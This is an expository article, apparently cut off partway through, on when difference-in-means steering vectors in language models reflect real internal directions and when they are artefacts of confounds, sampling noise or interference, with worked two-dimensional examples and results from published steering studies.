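# When difference-in-means steering vectors are robust and when they are artefacts

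## What is a difference-in-means steering vector, and what does using one assume?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to change what it writes. To make a difference-in-means vector, the researcher gives the model one set of texts that show some behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, and another set that do not. The researcher records the model's internal state on every text, averages the internal states for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of this vector to the internal state often makes the model refuse or flatter more, and subtracting it often has the reverse effect. The method took its present form in 2023, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) still lists it as a common way to estimate a steering direction.

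Adding a refusal vector can make a model refuse for several reasons. Many researchers infer that the model represents refusal as a direction in its internal space, and sometimes they are right. But the vector can also change behaviour because the example texts differed in some other respect, or because many quite different vectors would have had a similar effect. To tell these cases apart, we need to know exactly what the vector is and what must be true for a subtraction to isolate a concept.

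### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Braun (2025) describes the stages in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A tokenizer splits the input into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns that number into a vector, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Llama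 2 7B Chat, a Meta model used in several steering studies, has 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries.

An activation is the vector that a model holds at one layer and one token position. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it receives, and this running total is called the residual stream. Steering is possible because a vector added at layer 13, for example, becomes part of the total that later layers take as input.

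One can picture an activation as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction as a way of moving through that space. The coordinate axes of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using word vectors. If you apply a random linear transformation to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that read them, the model behaves identically although every coordinate has changed. A single coordinate is therefore unlikely to mean anything by itself, so researchers need another way to find the directions that matter, such as subtracting one activation from another.

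### The recipe

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its standard form. Contrastive Activation Addition starts from contrastive pairs, which are two inputs meant to differ only in whether the target behaviour is present. The paper uses multiple-choice questions with the answer already filled in. Braun's example, from a collection on short-sightedness, offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Option (A) is to wait and option (B) is to take the 10 dollars. The positive prompt consists of the question, the two options and the answer "B". The negative prompt is identical except that the answer is "A".

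The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activation at one chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. The prompts are identical up to that letter, so any difference between the two activations comes from the letter and from what the model computes about it given the question. Panickssery and colleagues checked that this computation covers more than the letter. When they let Llama 2 7B Chat continue after a filled-in answer, it typically justified that answer, even when it would ordinarily have disagreed.

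Averaging over N pairs gives the vector:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [ a(qᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(qᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

Here a(q, y) is the activation for question q with answer y, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that matches the behaviour, and yᵢ⁻ is the answer that does not. Each pair supplies one activation to each side, so the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, v = μ₊ − μ₋. Shuffling the pairs, so that each positive example is paired with the negative example from another question, therefore does not change v. The pairing helps only by ensuring that every question appears equally often on both sides.

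To steer, one replaces the activation a at the chosen layer with

a′ = a + λv

at every token position after the user's prompt. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes away from the behaviour.

Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours, using between 290 pairs (for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction) and 1,000 pairs (for sycophancy and for hallucination). Each vector took about five minutes to build on one graphics processor. They tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a multiplier of +1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and a multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. The sycophancy vector worked much less well. The average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 with both multipliers, to 0.60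 at +1 and 0.56 at −1. Larger multipliers made the model's free text worse, which limits how strongly one can steer.

*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the researcher's choices of the two groups of examples, the token positions and the rule for normalising lengths determine the resulting direction. A "sycophancy vector" is always specific to the dataset, layer, token position and model used to compute it.

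### From word arithmetic to activation addition

The idea that subtraction can isolate a meaning comes from word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that among vectors learned from large bodies of text, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one. Image-generation researchers used derived vectors in much the same way, most famously to add a smile to a face.

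Subramani and colleagues showed in 2022 that a vector can make a frozen language model produce a given sentence, but they had to find each vector by gradient descent. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a single subtraction. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference while the model processed a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, they subtracted the activations for a blank from those for "weddings". Adding the result at the best layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

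Li and colleagues independently shifted activations inside selected attention heads, along the direction from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. Zou and colleagues tried mean differences as one of several ways to locate concepts such as honesty. Contrastive Activation Addition mainly contributed a larger and tidier set of examples. A vector from a single pair also includes whatever else differs between the two prompts, so Panickssery and colleagues average over hundreds of pairs to reduce that noise.

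### Features, feature bases and superposition

The usual explanation of why the subtraction works starts from features. A feature is a property of the input that, on this view, the model represents as a direction: that the text is in French, say, or that the speaker is angry. Elhage and colleagues concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. They consider three, namely any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron; they lean towards the last without insisting on it. On their account an activation is a sum,

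a = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

in which Wⱼ is the direction of feature j and xⱼ is the strength with which that feature is present. For any one text, nearly all the strengths are zero. The set of directions is the feature basis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) expresses the same idea as a matrix with one column per feature, multiplied by a list of non-negative strengths of which only a fixed small number can differ from zero. "Basis" is loose usage here. In linear algebra a basis has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions, and a model may use far more.

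A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Two arrows on a sheet of paper can stand at right angles, so that the strength of one does not affect a reading along the other, but a third arrow has to lean towards or away from at least one of them. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to store five features in two numbers. When the features were rarely active, the network arranged them as a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, a reading along a neighbouring arrow gives the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31, although the neighbouring feature is absent. This false reading, called interference, does limited harm as long as features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step filters out the small readings.

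*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that once the represented features outnumber the dimensions, their directions must overlap. In thousands of dimensions each overlap can be slight, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that features are stored as directions from the claim that a linear operation can read them back, though both can hold for an exponential number of features.

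Researchers can't observe a model's feature basis directly, so they often estimate it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and raising its strength turned the model's answers towards the bridge. An SAE produces many unlabelled directions, and the researcher then has to work out what each one represents. With a difference in means, the researcher names the concept first and gets one direction for it, whether or not the model has a corresponding feature.

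### Three assumptions

Behind this is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. The strong version applies to all features and the weak version to some. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature isn't one of the "some". They propose that every such claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. By that standard, finding a gender direction in a model's last layer is little evidence for a sycophancy direction at layer 13.

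For a difference-in-means vector, the hypothesis amounts to three assumptions. The first is that the concept is a direction, so that more of the concept means further along a single line. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classes the difference in means as a displacement, a step from one place in the space to another. It contrasts this with a linear probe, a classifier that reads a concept off an activation as a weighted sum. Both are stored as the same number of entries, but they respond differently when an axis is rescaled. If every activation's entry on that axis becomes ten times larger, the displacement's entry also grows tenfold, while the probe's weight has to shrink tenfold to give the same reading. A vector that detects a concept accurately may therefore steer it poorly, and the reverse can also happen.

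The direction must also be the same for every input. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a concept as linearly encoded if there is a single unit vector u such that, for every pair of cases that differ only in the concept, the difference between their representations is a positive multiple of u. The differences may vary in length but not in direction. Real activations can at best approximate this, and calculating the average difference does not reveal when they are far from it. If half the differences pointed north and half pointed east, the average would point north-east, even though no pair differs in that direction. The calculation returns a vector for any two sets of texts, including two random halves of the same set.

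Finally, everything other than the concept has to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Wendler (2024), in *Steering large language models*, treats the average activation for each set of examples as the concept's contribution plus the average of the rest. If the rest has the same average in both sets, the subtraction leaves only the difference between the concept's two contributions. Otherwise, the vector also includes the difference between the averages of the rest.

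A mean activation can contain large components unrelated to the concept of interest. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then listed the words each average most strongly promoted. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive", probably because an offset common to all activations swamped the differences. After ojorgensen subtracted the general average, the fantasy list began with "Elven" and the science fiction list with "cosmic", but the sports list still looked muddled. Subtracting an average over stories of all genres instead removed the "story" component as well as the offset, leaving sports words such as "applause" and "scoreboard". These are a few informal examples from one layer, but they show why subtraction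 is needed and how much the result depends on what is subtracted.

A confound is any property other than the target that also differs between the two sides of a pair. Panickssery and colleagues reason that varying only the answer within a prompt cancels the confounds. But the answer letter differs in every pair, and they report that activations always separate by letter. The difference for the ten-dollar question therefore contains "B" minus "A" as well as impatience minus patience. Across a dataset, the letters cancel only if the matching answer is "A" about as often as "B". Even a well-balanced contrast can combine more than one feature. For example, ojorgensen points out that "Love" minus "Hate" may contain both more love and less hate, unless the two are opposite ends of one direction. Overlap between feature directions complicates the result further.

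### Five tests of a robustly encoded direction

A direction should count as robustly encoded if it passes tests of stability, transfer, selectivity, uniqueness and privileged treatment by the model. Successful steering alone is not enough to fully pass any of these tests.

A steering vector is *stable* if estimating it again, from a fresh sample of examples or from differently worded ones, gives nearly the same vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so 0.3 is far above chance, but two vectors with a cosine of 0.3 share only 9% of their squared length. Yao and colleagues add that cosines, unlike the difference in means itself, depend on the choice of coordinates. A steering experiment normally uses one estimate of the vector, so it doesn't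 show how much a second estimate would have differed.

A vector *transfers* if it works on inputs unlike those that produced it, such as inputs with other topics, formats or instructions to the model. Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on 50 held-out questions per behaviour, but these had the same multiple-choice format as the originals, and they had also used these questions to choose the layer. They also tested open-ended questions, with GPT-4 rating the answers on a ten-point scale, and the results were uneven. In Llama 2 7B Chat, changing the multiplier from −1 to +1 raised the corrigibility rating from 2.30 to 4.70. The same change with the refusal vector raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.42 to 0.89 on multiple-choice questions, but raised the rating of open-ended answers only from 4.60 to 4.62.

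*Selectivity* requires that the vector change the target behaviour and leave others alone. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal underlying steering theory, in which concepts that do not logically interfere have perpendicular directions, so moving along one has no side effects. Panickssery and colleagues checked for damage with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. This is reassuring about general competence but does not rule out changes in related traits. Braun cites a finding by Zou and colleagues that steering towards positive sentiment also made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

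A vector passes the test of *uniqueness* if no substantially different vector does the same job equally well. A steering experiment can show that adding one vector is enough to change the behaviour, but it doesn't show how many other vectors would also work. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) sorts steering vectors into those that come from activation differences, linear probes, unsupervised methods and training. It also cites a theoretical argument that steering with the mean difference is optimal under certain constraints, but many other vectors could still be nearly as good. If so, the difference in means may still be useful for controlling the behaviour, but it would be wrong to speak of *the* sycophancy direction.

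*Privileged treatment* means that the model's own computation handles the direction differently from an arbitrary direction. For instance, later layers might respond to it much more strongly than to a random vector of the same length, or the model's ordinary behaviour might depend on it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation, where a linear readout can recover the information, and using it, where later computation relies on it. Steering gives imperfect evidence about use. A long enough vector can push an activation into a region that ordinary text never reaches, which Braun raises as a possible explanation of steering failures. What the later layers do there may reveal little about how the model normally operates.

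Removing a direction tests more directly than adding one whether the unsteered behaviour depends on that direction. The two operations are not interchangeable, because the effect of adding a vector depends on its length, while the effect of removing it depends only on the line along which it points. Yao and colleagues take their example from Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, which used one difference-in-means vector in both ways. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues presented both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues argue that, strictly, the two results concern different mathematical objects.

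## What does subtracting the means recover when features overlap?

Superposition, in which the directions for different features overlap, does not alone bias a difference-in-means vector. A vector for flattery is inaccurate when some other feature also differs between the two sets of texts, or when the sets are too small. Overlap matters mainly afterwards, when the researcher adds the vector and later layers process the result.

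### The mean difference is a sum of shifts

Write an activation as a sum of feature directions Wⱼ with strengths xⱼ, plus an offset b that all activations share:

a = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Let feature 1 be the target. The directions Wⱼ are the same for every text, so averaging the activations over the positive texts only averages the strengths. The same holds for the negative texts. Subtracting one average from the other removes b and leaves

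v = Δ₁W₁ + Δ₂W₂ + Δ₃W₃ + …

where Δⱼ, the shift of feature j, is its average strength in the positive texts minus its average strength in the negative texts.

This derivation holds for any number of directions, at any angles to each other. If only the target feature's average differs between the two sets of texts, then v = Δ₁W₁, which points exactly along the target direction even if thousands of other directions overlap with it. The other features can be strong and can vary from text to text, but they cancel as long as each has the same average in both sets.

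Which features shifted cannot be determined from v alone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a network that stores two rarely active features in a single dimension. If the network gives them opposite directions, so that W₂ = −W₁, raising feature 1 by one unit gives the same v as lowering feature 2 by one unit. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' small network learned, raising both neighbours of a feature by one unit gives a vector of length 0.62 exactly along that feature's direction, although the feature has not changed. A sparse autoencoder favours explanations with few active features. Yao and colleagues note that sparsity reduces this ambiguity but does not generally eliminate it.

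The derivation also assumes that the sum is complete. If the model has a separate response to two features occurring together, that response can shift too, and its shift becomes part of v.

Three different problems can now arise:

- **Confounds.** Some Δⱼ other than the target's is not zero. More texts of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of the wrong sum.
- **Sampling noise.** The averages over a finite set of texts differ from the averages over all such texts. More texts do cure this.
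- **Interference.** The vector may be perfect, but adding it also changes what later layers read along overlapping directions. Better examples cannot prevent this.

### A worked example in the plane

In a hypothetical model with two-dimensional activations, the direction for flattery, the target, is (1, 0), and the direction for politeness is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6, so they overlap heavily.

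In a clean contrast, flattery averages 1 in the positive texts and 0 in the negative texts, while politeness averages 1 in both. The mean activations are (1.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8), and their difference is (1, 0), which is exactly the flattery direction.

If politeness now averages 1 in the positive texts but only 0.5 in the negative ones, it shifts half as much as flattery. The negative mean becomes (0.3, 0.4) and the difference becomes (1.3, 0.4). Its cosine with the flattery direction is 0.956, an error of about 17 degrees. If politeness were perpendicular to flattery, the same shift would give a cosine of 0.894. A confound that overlaps with the target therefore lowers the cosine less, which also makes the confound harder to notice.

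Steering with the perfect vector adds (1, 0) to an activation. If a later component reads politeness by taking the dot product with (0.6, 0.8), its reading rises by 0.6, even though the vector contains no politeness. If the confounded vector is scaled to raise the flattery reading as much as the perfect vector does, the politeness reading rises by 0.85. Overlap accounts for 0.6 of that increase and the confound for 0.25.

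The model may instead read politeness with the weights (0, 1.25), which give 1 for a unit of politeness and 0 for any amount of flattery. A component with these weights would not respond to the perfect vector at all. Such weights always exist for two features in two dimensions, unless the two directions lie on one line, but with more features than dimensions, no set of linear weights can isolate every feature. How much interference steering causes therefore depends on how later layers read the activation, which the mean difference does not measure.

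If the component has a threshold, side effects that are absent in a test at low strength can appear at a higher one. Suppose the component subtracts 0.7 from its dot product and outputs zero if the result is negative. Adding the perfect vector once to a text without politeness has no side effect, because the dot product is only 0.6. Adding it twice raises the dot product to 1.2, which gives an output of 0.5.

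### How many examples does the average need?

Let v be the mean difference over all the texts that could have been sampled, and let v̂ be its estimate from n positive and n negative texts, sampled independently. The estimate equals v plus an error e. Averaging n observations divides their variance by n, so the expected squared length of e is T/n, where T is the sum of the two classes' total variances. The signal-to-noise ratio S is the squared length of v divided by T.

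If the variance spreads over many of the thousands of dimensions, e is nearly perpendicular to v. By Pythagoras, the squared length of v̂ is then about |v|² + T/n, and the cosine between v̂ and v satisfies

cosine² ≈ |v|² / (|v|² + T/n) = 1 / (1 + 1/(nS))

Researchers can't measure this cosine directly because v is unknown. But two independent estimates share v and differ only in their errors, so the cosine between them is about 1/(1 + 1/(nS)), which is the square of each estimate's cosine with v. Researchers can measure the cosine between estimates by splitting the examples into two halves and computing a vector from each.

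The values below are arithmetic from the formula, not measurements of any model. The last column uses an illustrative signal-to-noise ratio of 0.02.

| n × S | Cosine with the true mean difference | Cosine between two independent estimates | n per class if S = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 5,000 |

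Contrastive pairs need fewer examples than this suggests. What the shared question adds to both activations cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so T should be the total variance of the pair differences, which is usually smaller. The approximation is less reliable if the variance lies mostly in a few directions, because the error can point partly along v.

The formula describes how close the estimate is to v, which need not be the target direction. In the confounded example, the estimate converges on (1.3, 0.4) as n grows, and its cosine with flattery converges on 0.956. Many small confounds can lower the cosine more than one large one. If twenty confounds are perpendicular to the target and to each other, and each shifts a quarter as much as the target, the cosine with the target falls to 0.67. Two large samples would still give almost identical vectors, because sampling noise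 is low, so stability doesn't show that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

### What can "an artefact of the basis" mean?

The coordinates in which a researcher writes down an activation are partly arbitrary, which raises the worry that a steering vector is too. Suppose we change coordinates by a′ = Ma + t, where M is an invertible matrix and t a constant vector. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so

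v′ = Mv = Δ₁MW₁ + Δ₂MW₂ + …

Every direction changes in the same way and the shifts don't change, so a vector that contained half as much politeness as flattery still contains half as much.

Cosines and lengths don't have this property. In the planar example, the M that leaves flattery at (1, 0) and moves politeness from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) also moves the confounded vector from (1.3, 0.4) to (1, 0.5). The confounded vector's cosine with flattery falls from 0.956 to 0.894, its length falls from 1.36 to 1.12, and the cosine between the two features falls from 0.6 to 0, even though the texts and the shifts stay the same.

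Yao and colleagues propose a test for when such a number is an artefact. If one can rewrite a model's weights so that the number changes but the function the model computes does not, then the number is a property of the choice of weights and not of the function. Whether cosines pass this test depends on where in the model they are measured. Attention compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector by their dot product, and one can transform all the queries by almost any invertible matrix if one transforms the keys to compensate. Cosines between keys therefore fail the test. This change leaves the residual stream alone, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there. Most current models also rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. That step is compatible with rotating the residual stream, which preserves cosines, but not with stretching it arbitrarily.

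The mean difference can be an artefact of the examples if several features shifted between the two sets, but it is not an artefact of the coordinates in this sense. Changing the coordinates would neither create nor remove that mixture of features. Describing the vector as "two parts flattery to one part politeness" can also be an artefact of the feature dictionary, since another dictionary may decompose the same vector differently.

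Differences in vector length also make steering multipliers hard to compare across studies. Yao and colleagues point out that Contrastive Activation Addition equalises the lengths of its vectors across behaviours but not across layers, although activations grow longer in later layers. Turner and colleagues' activation addition does not equalise lengths at all, so a multiplier of 2 is not the same intervention in both studies.

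### Reading a concept and writing it

A linear probe reads a concept instead of writing it, and the best weights for reading generally do not point along the mean difference.

Two standard probes are logistic regression, which fits the weights that best predict the labels, and linear discriminant analysis, which has a formula:

w = Σ⁻¹v

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction among texts with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if each class is normally distributed with the same covariance and data are unlimited. They also explain why this direction can be a poor estimate of the feature. If another feature overlaps with truth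 but varies independently of it, logistic regression tilts its weights away from that other feature, which reduces interference.

In the planar example, suppose politeness varies greatly within both classes and there is little other noise. The probe's weights then approach a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to politeness and 37 degrees away from flattery. This happens even in the confounded contrast, because the inverse covariance suppresses the difference in politeness between the classes along with the variation within them. The probe is therefore the better detector, unless politeness follows the label perfectly. In that case, politeness does not vary within the classes, so it cannot be identified as a separate feature.

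Used as a steering vector, however, (0.8, −0.6) adds 1.25 units of flattery and subtracts 0.75 units of politeness. If a component reads politeness by taking the dot product with (0.6, 0.8), this vector leaves its reading unchanged, while the true flattery vector, (1, 0), raises it by 0.6. If the component uses the weights (0, 1.25) instead, the first vector lowers its reading by 0.75, while the true flattery vector leaves it unchanged. Which vector has the smaller side effect depends on the component that reads it, so it has to be tested experimentally.

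### Marks and Tegmark's causal comparison

Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment on Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built vectors from simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", and tested them on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The prompt gave two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and asked for the label of a third. They added the vector to the model's activations at the last few tokens of the third statement, because they had found by swapping activations that these positions influence the answer. They scored the result so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

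The table gives Marks and Tegmark's scores for turning false statements into true ones.

| Texts used to build the vector | 13B, mean difference | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
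| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict how well they steered. The mean difference steered much better in the smaller model. In the larger model its lead was narrower, and logistic regression was slightly better at turning true statements into false ones with both sets of city statements.

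Part of the gap may come from the vectors' different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would make its own probe score that statement the same as the average true one. Under this scaling, the mean-difference vector is v itself, while the vector for a probe at an angle to v has length |v| times the cosine of that angle, so it is always shorter. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

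The last row is evidence against treating successful steering as proof that a vector represents truth. Marks and Tegmark built that vector from nonfactual text ending in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely, rather than from true and false statements. As a classifier of truth, it did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet it moved the 13-billion-parameter model's truth judgements by 0.70, nearly as much as the vector from city statements. They suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements.

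The rows with opposites illustrate how shifts cancel. A model might represent close association, as between Paris and France. True statements about cities have more of this association than false ones when the statements are plain, but less when they are negated, as in "The city of Paris is not in France". Pooling both kinds brings the average shift in close association towards zero while the shift in truth remains. In the table, pooling improves the city vector from 0.77 to 0.85.

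The same remedy failed for "larger" and "smaller" in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the score fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising because the pooled probe had become more accurate. Cancellation could explain this too. They found that true and false statements in the two sets separate in opposite directions in that model, so the pooled mean difference should be short. A short vector can classify well but steers weakly. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separate in the same direction, and the score hardly changed.

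### A worst-case guarantee

A theoretical argument also supports steering with the mean difference. Nora Belrose published it in 2023 through EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Suppose the model's own version of the concept is a weighted sum β·a + α, with unknown weights β. This version may differ from the researcher's. For example, the labels might record what is true, while the model's version matches what people widely believe. Belrose assumes only that the weighted sum predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess.

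It follows that β·v is positive. Otherwise, the average reading would be no higher for positive examples than for negative ones. Under any convex loss that rewards higher readings on positive examples, replacing every reading with the overall average would then make the predictions no worse, which contradicts the assumption that the reading does better than a constant. Adding v therefore always raises the model's reading.

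No other direction has this guarantee. Any other direction has a component perpendicular to v, and some readings that satisfy the assumption have such large weights opposite to that component that moving along the direction lowers the reading. If we know nothing more about β, the mean difference is the safest choice. The argument holds in any coordinates, because β changes with v so that β·v stays the same. EleutherAI later gave a similar result for erasing a concept instead of adding it.

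Although the result is described as "optimal", it guarantees only the sign of the effect, not a minimum size. It also covers only a linear reading of one activation, whereas real models apply many nonlinear steps afterwards. The guarantee holds for every such reading that predicts the labels, including readings of confounds, so if politeness shifts along with flattery, adding v raises the politeness reading too. The result explains why mean differences often work, but it doesn't show that they affect only the intended concept.

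### Which inner product?

Someone who knows how the model reads its concepts can aim for selectivity directly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) does this at the model's output, where the model takes the dot product of the final activation with a vector for each word in the vocabulary. The larger the dot product, the more probable the word. The final activation's dot product with the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" therefore indicates whether the model is about to name a woman or a man.

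Park and colleagues then require the steering vector to have a positive dot product with this reading vector and a dot product of zero with the reading vectors of all concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French. They prove that adding this vector makes "queen" more probable relative to "king" without changing the odds between "king" and "roi". If the reading vectors in the plane are (1, 0) for flattery and (0.6, 0.8) for politeness, the steering vector (0.8, −0.6) meets these conditions for flattery.

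A mean difference would recover such a vector from pairs of contexts like "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" if the two contexts in each pair differed only in the probabilities the model assigns for the target concept. This is a stricter condition than looking matched to a human, and Park and colleagues concede that such pairs are hard to find in practice.

They also show that training does not determine the geometry at the output. If the word vectors are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the final activations by the inverse of its transpose, every dot product between the two stays the same, and so do the model's predictions, but cosines between word vectors can change. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, the rule that defines angles and lengths, under which independent concepts are perpendicular. Under this inner product, a concept's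 reading vector and steering vector coincide. They estimate the inner product from the covariance of the word vectors, which amounts to whitening them, or rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha et al., 2025) disputes what one can learn from the resulting right angles. Golechha and colleagues applied the same whitening to made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and to word vectors generated at random rather than taken from a trained model. These came out nearly perpendicular too, as did joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and whitening makes the vocabulary's vectors more so. A right angle after whitening is therefore weak evidence that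 a model keeps two concepts separate. The objection does not affect the algebra, and reading vectors still differ from steering vectors under the ordinary inner product.

### When features that occur together point the same way

The expected interference depends on how much features overlap. If their directions were random, they would overlap very little. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given target would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with that target.

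Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that when k out of m features with random directions are active, dot-product readings stay within a fixed error with high probability if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to k log m. A guarantee that covers every possible combination of active features requires the number of dimensions to grow nearly in proportion to k². Putting numbers into the high-probability bound shows that 4,096 dimensions are enough for about 30 active features out of 100,000, with all errors below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. The bound assumes that there is no other noise and that no feature's strength exceeds 1. A large steering multiplier breaks the second assumption.

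Trained networks may not arrange their features at random. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. The lists covered 10,000 common words, and the network compressed each list into between 200 and 1,000 numbers in the main experiments. Words that occur together often received similar directions, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. Interference between such words can then help. For example, if "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" correctly raises the reading for "Christmas". In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better when given the passage's other words too than when given "Beatles" alone. A threshold often filtered out the false readings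 that interference would have produced.

The network is far simpler than a language model, but if language models arrange features in a similar way, confounding features will tend to overlap with the target feature. For example, texts about Christmas mention December more often than other texts do, so the difference in means would include the December direction, which would itself be similar to the Christmas direction. As with flattery and politeness, the contaminated vector would still have a high cosine similarity with the pure one. To remove the confound, the researcher would have to deliberately match the texts for how often they mention December.

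*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the effective interference between two features as the product of three quantities: the overlap of their directions, how often they are active together, and the average product of their strengths when they are. So even features whose directions overlap heavily do not interfere if they never occur in the same text. The paper applies this measure to sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model and does not study steering.

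But steering changes the second of those quantities. Suppose flattery and politeness each occur in 10% of activations and together in 1%. Adding a flattery vector at every token makes flattery present in every activation, so the two occur together in 10% of them. Their effective interference rises tenfold, even if the vector adds only an ordinary amount of flattery. Measurements on unsteered text can therefore understate the side effects of steering, including any that the model's thresholds would normally filter out.

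## Can we tell in advance whether a vector will be stable and will steer?

A researcher can partly predict how well a vector will steer from the activations used to compute it. Steering tends to work better when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations lie far apart relative to their spread. However, most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and a confound can make a vector score well on both measures.

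### How many pairs does a vector need?

Braun studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of two-option questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector at layer 13 from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared their vectors with the reference. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

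These cosines overstate the stability somewhat, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. By the sampling formula in the previous section, a cosine of 0.95 between the reference and a vector from a 150-pair subset corresponds to about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150 pairs. Much smaller samples are unreliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report that vectors from 5 to 30 examples vary so much that they hide any difference between prompt formats.

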